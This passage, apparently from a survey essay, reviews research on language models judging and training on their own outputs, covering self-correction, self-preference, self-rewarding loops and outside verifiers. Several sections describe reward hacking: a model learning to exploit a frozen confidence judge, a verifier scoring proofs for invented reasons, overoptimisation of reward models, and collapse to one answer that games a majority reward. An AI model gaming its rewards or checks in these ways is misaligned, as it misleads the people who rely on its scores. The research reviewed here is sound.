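| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
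| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-4 was tested on only 200 of the GSM8K questions, so its drop amounts to 13 questions. Llama-2's score fell by between 4 and 19 points in the first review, depending on which of three prompts was used. The wrong options on the commonsense questions often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues think that asking GPT-3.5 to review its answer pushed it to pick another one. Scores consistently fell, though, and they conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was right.

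In one test, three copies of GPT-3.5 debated GSM8K problems by criticising each other's answers. After nine responses, the debate got 83.0% of the problems right, but a majority vote over nine separate answers got 88.2%.

Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 15 rounds to criticise and revise its own solutions to puzzles and planning problems. One problem was to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points matched. Another, Blocksworld, was to rearrange stacks of blocks. They also used a disguised version of Blocksworld that replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words. Separately, they measured how often GPT-4 misjudged a proposed solution.

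| Task | Solved at first attempt | Solved with self-criticism | Right solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 21% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 96% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 15% | 19% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 97% | 0.5% |

GPT-4 rejected almost every colouring, and it accepted a slightly larger share of the wrong ones than of the right ones, so its approval was, if anything, weak evidence that a colouring was wrong. This failure is striking because checking a colouring only requires comparing two colours at a time.

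The Game of 24 result is harder to explain, because according to the odds formula, a judge with those error rates should raise accuracy from 5% to about 29%, but accuracy fell to 3%. One possible reason is that Stechly and colleagues measured the error rates on 1,000 puzzles but tested the full procedure on only the last 100, which take people the longest. Another is that GPT-4's criticisms often contained mistakes, which then went back into the prompt. Self-criticism did help on ordinary Blocksworld, so these experiments don't show that it always fails.

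### Choosing without revising

Revision tests two abilities at once, since a model can spot an error and still fail to fix it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) tested choosing between answers without requiring revision. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, asking them both to produce an answer and to choose one from several options. On ten of the 13, at least one of the models did better than people at producing answers but worse at choosing them. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of an article when the other options were plainly off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways.

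In another part of the study, the models answered questions about their own text. GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design. People would rarely make this mistake about a story they had written. However, the study compares the models with people throughout, and a model that is worse than people at choosing answers can still be better at choosing them than at writing them.

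In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers to each question from a model, then compared the score of a randomly chosen answer with the score of the one the same model picked as best. In 54 of 56 combinations of model and task, the model's pick gave no statistically significant improvement over the random one. On trivia, the smallest Llama-2 model's picks were right 20% of the time, compared with 37% for random choice.

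This doesn't establish that the gap is zero. The larger Llama-3 model improved slightly on all four tasks, including by 1.1 points on GSM8K, and a test of this size could easily miss a real gain of a point or two. Song and colleagues reported gaps mostly between 2 and 8 points for Qwen-2 models. Models of that period had at best a small ability to pick out their own better answers, except on a few tasks like sudoku.

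### What changed with reasoning models

Developers now train most leading models to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. This reasoning often contains corrections, such as "Wait, that's wrong", so these models check themselves without being asked.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, suggests why the older models didn't. The experiment plants the same error in two places. In one version the user says that 1 + 1 is 3, and in the other the model's own reply already says so and the model has to continue from there. The blind spot measures how much the model's success depends on who made the error:

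$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{success rate when the error is the model's}}{\text{success rate when the error is the user's}}$$

If a model corrects 80% of the user's errors but 28% of its own, its blind spot is 65%, because the second rate is 65% lower than the first. The average blind spot across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models could evidently detect the errors, because they corrected the same errors when the user made them.

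Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error removed most of the blind spot. With its reasoning mode switched off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of planted errors, and adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%. With reasoning switched on, it recovered from 89.4%. Reasoning models generally had little or no blind spot.

Tsui traces the difference to the training examples. The typical answer in the collections used for ordinary chat models contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while answers in two large collections written by reasoning models typically contain 30 to 170. Training a small Llama model on about 5,000 such examples, almost none of them mathematical, reduced its blind spot on mathematics by 76%.

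These figures probably overstate how much a model can fix. Every test case contained an error, so asking the model to reconsider could hardly make its answers worse. In Huang's experiments, most first answers were right, and reconsidering made the results worse. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. When Tsui showed models errors they had really made but attributed them to someone else, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Models seem to judge most of their real mistakes to be correct, regardless of whom the mistakes are attributed to.

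Reasoning models gain little from checking their answers after writing them. Lu and colleagues had 37 models judge answers to nine sets of problems, including logic puzzles, mathematics and factual questions. Models gained least from judging their own answers, and the strongest reasoning models gained close to nothing. Phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

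The earlier example shows why this would happen. The better judge accepts 24 right answers and 14 wrong ones. If the model applies this test while it is still reasoning, it will submit roughly those 38 answers. If it then applies the same test again, it will accept all 38, and the share that is right will stay at 63%. So a small gap in a reasoning model can mean that the model has already used its judgement rather than that it has none.

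A second look can still help when a task offers a definite test. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five newer models to revise their answers without any outside help. One task, known as SAT, is to choose true or false for each of a set of variables so that a list of conditions all hold. The model only has to go through the list to check its answer. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 were typical, in percentages of all questions:

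| Task | Right before | Right after | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Hard reasoning, open answers | 28.8 | 31.9 | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| Expert exam, multiple choice | 11.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |

On SAT, the five models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one when revising, and Gemini 3 Pro went from 97% to 100%. On the other tasks, many of the corrections were offset by new errors. The gains on the expert exam may not reflect much judgement either. On five-option questions, a model that is right only 11% of the time would raise its score to about 22% by switching every answer to another option at random.

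When asked to revise its clues in the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed them on about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Huang's team saw the same pattern three years earlier in GPT-3.5, which changed its answers more because it was asked to than because they were faulty. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with a vote among fresh answers, so the extra computation could explain part of the benefit on the harder tasks.

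Training a model to check answers can make it better at checking. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), one Qwen2.5 base model accepted 93% of its right answers to mathematics problems before such training, but also a large number of wrong ones. After training, its verdicts were much more accurate, though it rejected somewhat more right answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that this kind of training also helps small models judge solutions from other models. Practice at solving problems evidently can't replace it, since Lu and colleagues found that reasoning training made two families of models more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

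### Do models favour their own work?

When no definite test exists, a model may favour its own answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) distinguishes self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of people or other models, from self-recognition, its ability to tell them apart. A model could have either without the other, but the study found that models that were better at recognising their own outputs also favoured them more strongly.

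*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) offers a simpler explanation. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and it is low when the model gives the text a high likelihood. The judges in this study favoured low-perplexity answers more than human raters did, whether or not the judge had written them. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a general preference for familiar text would look like favouritism. In that case, the judge's verdict would still partly reflect likelihood rather than quality.

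Familiarity doesn't seem to fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the answers each judge found most predictable. On a scale where 1 means no self-preference, the judges still scored 1.48 on coding problems, but only 1.03 on health questions. Self-preference was also stronger for answers that the judge correctly identified as its own.

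Some self-preference is justified, because a strong model's answers often are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated justified from unjustified self-preference by using mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. They had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, the largest Qwen2.5 model was correct 97% of the time when it preferred its own.

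When the model's own answer was wrong and the other one was right, however, it still preferred its own 86% of the time. Both this and the high figure above are possible if the model was seldom wrong when the other was right. Suppose exactly one answer is right in each of 100 pairs, and the model's own is right in 96 of them. A judge that always chose the model's own answer would be right 96% of the time without reading either one. Several of the seven opponents were small, weak models, so the high figure is only modest evidence of judgement. The 86% is more informative, and it tended to be higher for stronger models. Chen and colleagues found that it fell when the judge reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

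*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) also criticises earlier measures for mixing bias with real differences in quality. One way to avoid this is to compare different judges' verdicts on the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and each ranked all eight answers. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Differences in quality can't explain this gap, because every judge ranked the same answers. Even the two models that the panel ranked last placed their own answers higher than the other judges did. Models that judge descriptions of images show a similar bias, although *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found relatively little of it in GPT-4o.

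### Mistakes that the judge shares

A model may prefer its own wrong answers because the arguments that led to them still look sound when it acts as judge, rather than because the answers are its own. It would then accept the same answers from anyone. Lu and colleagues found evidence for this: the more a judge's own solutions resembled another model's, the more often it accepted that model's wrong answers.

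The obvious remedy is to use a different judge, and in Lu and colleagues' experiments models gained most from judges outside their own family. Several judges should be better still. If three judges like the better one in the earlier example make their mistakes independently, an answer that all three accept has odds of 3/7 × 4 × 4 × 4 of being right, a probability of about 96%. If all three make exactly the same mistakes, the probability is 63%, the same as with one judge.

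Real judges share some, but not all, of the errors of the models they judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer, and also between models that were individually more accurate. A more accurate judge may therefore be less independent of the model it judges.

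Choosing a judge from another company may not be enough. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of judges from different companies were about as correlated as those of judges from the same company. This need not conflict with Lu's result, because Lu and colleagues compared a judge with the model it was judging, while this study compared judges with one another. In up to 28% of the study's comparisons between two systems, one system won by a significant margin when every judge's vote counted as separate evidence, but the result was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for shared errors.

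Different kinds of judges can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of automatic judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they were told to avoid its known weaknesses and used more reasoning. However, the study counted disagreement with human raters as error, so it couldn't determine whether the judges had all learned the same mistakes in training or the raters had followed unwritten conventions.

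## What happens when a model is trained on its own verdicts?

If a model's verdicts contain some information about quality, a developer can train on them, so that the model writes better answers to begin with. The basic loop has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. The model scores them, by grading them, voting among them or measuring its own confidence.
3. A program keeps the best answers as training examples, or turns the scores into rewards.
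4. Training adjusts the model, and the loop starts again with the new version.

Nobody has to mark the answers, but a mistake in judging can affect the next round's verdicts as well as its answers, because the generator and the judge share parameters and step 4 changes both.

### An early self-rewarding model

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran this loop on Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first trained the model on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of judging, which they kept only if the scores matched human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new request and graded each out of five, with points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. They paired the best answer with the worst and trained the model to be more likely to write the better one.

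When the model had been trained only on human examples, GPT-4 preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time. This rose to 15.4% after one round of self-training and 20.4% after two. The model also became a better judge, and its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% of pairs. However, training on human-checked examples of judging had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, a much larger gain than the model's own verdicts produced.

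Some of the apparent improvement may be due to length, because the answers became 2.3 times as long and automatic judges tend to favour longer answers. The researchers' own blind ratings also favoured the later models, but covered only 50 requests. Mathematical ability barely improved, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helped the model use what it already knew.

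The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a successor called meta-rewarding, in which the model also grades its own grading. Its designers worried that the judge would stop improving and that the generator would learn to exploit it.

### Rewarding the majority answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces grading with a vote among the model's own answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Answers that match the label earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. Zuo and colleagues trained the model on the test questions without the correct answers. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%.

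Two questions that don't affect each other can illustrate what the reward does. The model gives one answer to each question 40% of the time, another 35% and a third 25%. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer and keeps the ratio between the other two the same.

| Rounds of training | Share of the 40% answer | Share of the 35% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% |
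| 1 | 57% | 25% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Training pushes the probability of the 40% answer towards 1 and that of the 35% answer towards 0, even when the 35% answer is right. With one question where the 40% answer is right and one where the 35% answer is right, average accuracy rises from 37.5% to 50%, which a majority vote would have achieved without any training. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves the general result that this reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

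A real vote is also noisy. With these percentages and 64 samples, the 35% answer beats the 40% answer almost three times in ten, so early votes can push training toward either answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the field still lacks a formal account of when such labels are reliable.

Zuo and colleagues suggest that wrong labels might do little harm because a wrong answer that differs from the label still correctly gets a reward of 0, which they call a "lucky hit". On AIME, the vote initially produced the right label for only 37% of problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 12, and in ten samples 15 appears three times, while 12 and six other numbers appear once each. The vote makes 15 the label, but the six other wrong answers still correctly get 0.

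A reward can be accurate for most answers and still fail to improve the model. In the example, the only answer that training favours is wrong. A reward that gave 0 to every answer would be 90% accurate here and teach the model nothing.

More surprisingly, training can make a model more accurate than the majority vote it started from. On one set of competition problems, a smaller Qwen model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote accuracy. This couldn't happen in the two-question example, so practice on some questions must have improved the model's answers to others.

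Part of what carried over was probably just the ability to finish an answer within the token limit. Before training, the smaller model solved 26% of the easiest problems in MATH-500, another set of competition problems, but 36% of the middling ones, which is hard to explain by difficulty. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training they averaged 624 tokens and 71% were right. An answer that is cut off at the limit can fail even on an easy problem, so learning to stop sooner would help on every problem.

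### Rewarding confidence

A vote needs final answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most proofs. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, avoid this with a method called Intuitor, whose only reward is the model's confidence as it writes. They use a measure called self-certainty:

$$\text{self-certainty}(o\mid q) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|\mathcal V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal V}\log\big(|\mathcal V|\;p(j\mid q,o_{<i})\big)$$

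Here $q$ is the question, $o$ an answer of $|o|$ tokens and $\mathcal V$ the vocabulary. At each position, the inner sum measures how far the model's probabilities are from uniform. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.25 each score 0, while 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08. The score at a position doesn't depend on which token the model sampled there. A confident answer is one whose tokens keep leading to positions where the model puts most of its probability on a few next tokens.

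Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with three different rewards. These are the percentages it then got right on two mathematics tests and two programming tests:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Writing code | Predicting a program's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
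| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Training a model on its own confidence worked almost as well as training it with an answer key on mathematics, and better on programming, which none of the training problems involved. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reward favours reasoning the model can follow, since its answers became longer and it began explaining its code before writing it. A smaller model's score on GSM8K rose from 0.2% to 71.1%, but before training it had responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of that gain must come from learning to respond in the expected form.

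### Where the improvement comes from

These rewards can make the model more accurate, which is odd because they are computed from its own outputs. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) explains this as sharpening. Computing the likelihood of a given answer is easy, but finding the likeliest of all possible answers can be extremely hard. A model may therefore rate a good answer highly but seldom write it. Training can do this search in advance and store the result in the model's parameters.

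In the simplest version, the reward for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is its log-likelihood under the original model, $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$. Maximising this reward minus the usual penalty for drift, weighted by $\beta$, gives the whole-output sharpening described earlier, with $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$. As $\beta$ shrinks, nearly all the probability moves to the most likely answer, $y^*(x)$. Greedy decoding is certain to find this answer once its probability exceeds one half, so training doesn't have to move all the probability there.

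The training can only work if the model sometimes writes that answer already. Huang, Block and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose the most likely answer has a probability of 1 in 20 on half the questions and 1 in 1,000 on the other half. The coefficient is then the average of 20 and 1,000, which is 510. With 50 samples per question, the model writes its most likely answer at least once on 92% of the first half but only 5% of the second. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws samples from the original model and looks up their likelihoods needs a number of samples at least roughly proportional to this coefficient. A method that deliberately explores unusual answers during training sometimes needs fewer.

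The original model produces every sample and every score in this loop, so no outside information about the right answers enters it. The data-processing inequality implies that processing cannot add any. Processing can still be useful, in the way that telling someone the factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97 saves them work even though the number already determines its factors. People still influence the loop by choosing the questions, the type of score and when to stop.

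The theory guarantees that training finds answers the model rates highly, but experiments have to show whether those answers are correct. Huang, Block and colleagues found that choosing the most likely of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding, and that one small model tended to assign higher likelihood to its correct solutions to mathematics problems than to its incorrect ones. This fits the earlier evidence that likelihood is a fair guide for choosing between drafts a model actually wrote.

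### Did the verdicts cause the gains?

A model can improve after training on its own verdicts even when the verdicts contribute little to the improvement. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a series of increasingly bad rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
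| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A popular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (rewards given at random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The model's judgement added about 6 points compared with random rewards. Someone who had run only the majority-vote experiment could easily have concluded that it added 27.

One clue is that this model often writes its reasoning as Python code, although it can't run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. After training with the bad rewards, the share of answers written this way rose from 65% to 90% or more. This shift can't be the whole explanation, because moving from 65% to 90% would have added only about 8 percentage points to accuracy if accuracy within each style had stayed the same.

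It is also strange that random rewards change the model in any consistent direction. Shao, Li and colleagues favour an explanation based on a limit in GRPO, the training algorithm they used. The limit stops an update from changing a token's probability by more than a certain proportion, say 20%. A token with probability 0.1 can rise only to 0.12. For a token with probability 0.9, the ceiling would be 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit restricts its decreases but not its increases. Random rewards could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

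*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews two rival explanations. The first is that the model had already seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards gave steady improvement. The second explanation is that strong models benefit from noisy training more generally. *Checking the Checkers* reports that some models outside the Qwen family also improved, and that the bias from the limit looked too small to matter. It leaves the question open.

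*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that the input matters even when the reward is meaningless. It trained a model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the outcome depended strongly on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem preceded the tokens.

These results weaken the case for TTRL more than the case for Intuitor. When Shao, Li and colleagues tried TTRL on models outside the Qwen family, it often produced no gain, although Zuo's team had reported gains for several non-Qwen models, including a rise from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 for a Llama model. Zhao and colleagues did compare confidence with random rewards, and the random rewards made the model collapse, which is fairly good evidence that confidence contributed something.

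### When training goes on too long

When a model is rewarded for matching its own majority answer, the easiest way to raise the reward is to give the same answer to every question. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports this behavior in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was trained on its own majority answers, with the labels updated as the model changed. On two sets of problems, the model matched the peak accuracy of training with an answer key. On a third, harder set of about 17,000 problems, its accuracy on separate tests rose for 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model was now writing more or less random tokens, followed by the same final answer to every question.

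A model can reach this state while still able to reason correctly about a problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a small Qwen model trained on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, after deriving the right formula. Both answers earned the full reward because every sample for each question gave 0.

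The questions in the two-question example didn't affect each other. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) argues that such influence between questions causes collapse. In its theory, collapse sets in abruptly above a certain number of questions, and doubling the strength of the influence cuts that number to about a quarter. The theory also predicts that models that start out confident never collapse. But its predictions of which real training runs would collapse were right no more often than always predicting collapse.

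The same influence between questions presumably lets self-training beat the initial vote, so developers can't simply remove it. Shafayat and colleagues found three things that helped:

- stopping early, using a small set of problems with known answers to spot the peak
- taking the majority labels from the original model and never updating them
- training only on the third of the problems where the model's votes agreed most

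Only the first needs answers from outside. Training on very few problems also seems safe. When trained on the 30 AIME problems, the model soon gave the same answer on every attempt at a given problem, so it had nothing more to learn from.

Zhao and colleagues found that a model can learn to exploit a fixed judge. When they scored confidence with a frozen copy of the original model, the model in training learned within about 100 steps to add an extra, already solved problem to the end of its answer, which raised its score but wrecked its accuracy. Scoring with the current model prevented this. The result is compatible with the earlier finding about stored labels. A stored label accepts one answer per question, so training can exploit only the label's mistakes, whereas a frozen model scores any text, so training can search for texts that it overrates.

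The second failure has a longer history. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model as a stand-in for human judges and trained others to imitate it. When they trained a language model against an imitation, the stand-in's score rose at first and then fell, even as the imitation's score kept rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives their formula for the true score:

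$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model and its data (this $\beta$ is not the penalty weight). The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is always about 2.7 times as far from the start. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the score peaks at a distance of about 2.7 and returns to zero at about 7.4. The 2024 study found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

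The formula also applies when a model judges its own outputs. Like a reward model's verdicts, the model's own can be right about ordinary answers but wrong about the unusual ones that training produces.

### Training on unfiltered and filtered outputs

Training on generated outputs without any verdicts can lead to model collapse, in which quality and variety decline over the generations as each model learns from the last one's outputs. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to this problem. Rare things tend to disappear first. Suppose 1% of a model's pictures show lighthouses, and the next model learns from 100 of those pictures. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 shows a lighthouse, and if the next model never produces one, no later model will learn to.

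How serious model collapse is depends on what happens to the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse didn't occur when generated data was added to the real data instead of replacing it. But *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse, and that recovery is then nearly impossible. Keeping the real data seems a sensible precaution either way.

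The other remedy is to filter the outputs before training on them. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested this on a numerical task and on summarising news, and found that even an imperfect verifier could prevent the decline. But the filter's errors accumulate if they always favour the same kind of output. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of proofs in one style and 60% of equally good proofs in another, and each new model reproduces the accepted mix. The odds of the first style grow by a third each round. Starting from an even split, its share reaches 81% after five rounds and 95% after ten.

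*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports a similar problem for organisations that filter against only their own slice of the data, because the examples they keep don't capture the variety of the full data. A model that filters by its own judgement is in much the same position. It can remove outputs with faults it recognises, but each round also removes some good outputs that it underrates.

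### Starting from human judgements of proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2, the proof-writing model from the first section, shows how far a model can go in judging its own work when people provide the first scores. Shao, Luo and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had a model write proofs, and trained the verifier on experts' scores for a sample of the proofs.

This verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons. So the experts also scored the verifier's written analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to check whether the faults an analysis reported were real. Adding the meta-verifier's scores to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96.

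The generator also needed training in judgement. When it had to write a proof and assess it together, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find the flaws. Once it was also rewarded for accurate self-assessment, it could revise a proof until it found nothing more to fix. When it picked the best of its 32 attempts at a problem, the verifier scored its choice well above the average attempt.

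As the proofs improved, marking them took the experts longer, and in the last two rounds of training the models did all of it:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks several times whether the fault is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score.
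4. If no confirmed fault turns up, the proof gets full marks. Unclear cases are discarded or go to an expert.

This is a much stricter test than a majority vote among verdicts. Suppose each analysis has only a 20% chance of catching a subtle flaw. A majority vote among 64 analyses would almost certainly pass the proof. But on average about 13 of the 64 would report the flaw, and if the analyses were independent, the chance that none did would be less than one in a million.

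Experts graded the final system's work on real competition problems. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. This took a lot of computation, with at least 64 candidate proofs per problem, 64 analyses of each proof and up to 16 rounds of revision. The results are strong evidence that the system's verdicts track the validity of proofs on contest problems, but they don't measure how much the two rounds without human marking contributed.

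People supplied the problems, the grading rules, the first scores for proofs and the scores for analyses. The models later labeled harder proofs by applying what they had learned from those scores. This procedure can catch a flaw that the verifier usually misses, but if the verifier always misses a flaw, the proof gets full marks and training rewards the generator for leaving the flaw in.

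## What does a check from outside the model add?

Only something outside a model, such as a program, an experiment or a person, can catch a flaw that the model always misses. In the simplest arrangement, the model generates answers and the outside check filters them.

This matters most when right answers are rare. The better judge in the earlier example accepted 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. On a research problem, perhaps one attempt in 10,000 is right, and the same judge would accept about 2,500 wrong answers for every right one. With a check that never accepts a wrong answer, the model just has to try often enough to produce a right one. In 30,000 independent attempts, it has a 95% chance of doing so at least once.

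### Programs that score programs

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) describes FunSearch as a pretrained language model paired with a systematic evaluator. Google DeepMind (2023) introduced it as a way to get verifiably correct discoveries from models that often make things up.

Its best-known result concerns cap sets in a grid of 6,561 points, each with eight coordinates that can be 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these points with no three in a line, where lines can wrap around the edges of the grid. The largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. Any two points determine exactly one third point on their line, so a program can check the new set by going through its 130,816 pairs and confirming that the third point is never in the set.

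FunSearch looks for a program that builds a large cap set, rather than for the set itself:

1. A person writes the evaluator and most of a program, leaving one function for the model to improve. For cap sets, this function gives each point a priority. The rest of the program adds points in order of priority and skips any that would complete a line.
2. The system puts some of the best functions so far into a prompt.
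3. The language model writes a new version.
4. The evaluator runs the program and scores it, here by the size of the cap set. It discards programs that fail.
5. The new function joins the collection, and the loop returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve (2025) follows the same plan but can rewrite much larger pieces of code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying mutations and the evaluator determining fitness. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct, top-ranked programs go back into the database. The system also keeps the database varied, for instance by taking length and complexity into account as well as score, because it could otherwise fill up with near-copies of one early success.

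This basic loop does not use the model's assessment of its own programs. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, which suggests that much of these systems' performance comes from the loop and the evaluator rather than from one company's model.

People still have to design the evaluator correctly. Suppose an evaluator for packing circles into a square ignores overlaps smaller than a millionth, to allow for rounding errors. A thorough search will probably find packings with overlaps just under that limit, because they score slightly better. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the hidden constraints needed to steer it towards valid solutions. Much of the judgement in these systems therefore comes from people, who revise the criterion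 after seeing which solutions it accepts, much as Tao revised the goals for mathematics.

### What Lean checks

A program can test a cap set directly, but it can't test a statement about all whole numbers by trying them one at a time. That requires a proof, and Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The statement that two odd numbers have an even sum looks like this:

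```
theorem odd_add_odd (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) : Even (a + b)
```

The part before the last colon introduces two whole numbers, `a` and `b`, and assumes that both are odd. The part after it is the conclusion. In Lean, "odd" means that $a = 2k+1$ for some whole number $k$, and "even" means that the number equals $r + r$ for some $r$. A proof takes $k$ from the first assumption and a similar number $m$ from the second, uses $k+m+1$ as $r$, and shows that the two sides of the equation are equal. A small component called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, whether a professor or a language model.

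Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) shows how far an outside check can go. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of the theorem ran to 129 pages and took people months to verify. In 11 days, Claude wrote a version in Lean with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. No person could sensibly read all of that, but Lean checks the proof, so a reader who wants to know what Claude proved only needs to read the short final statement and the definitions it relies on.

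### Who checked the mathematics of 2026

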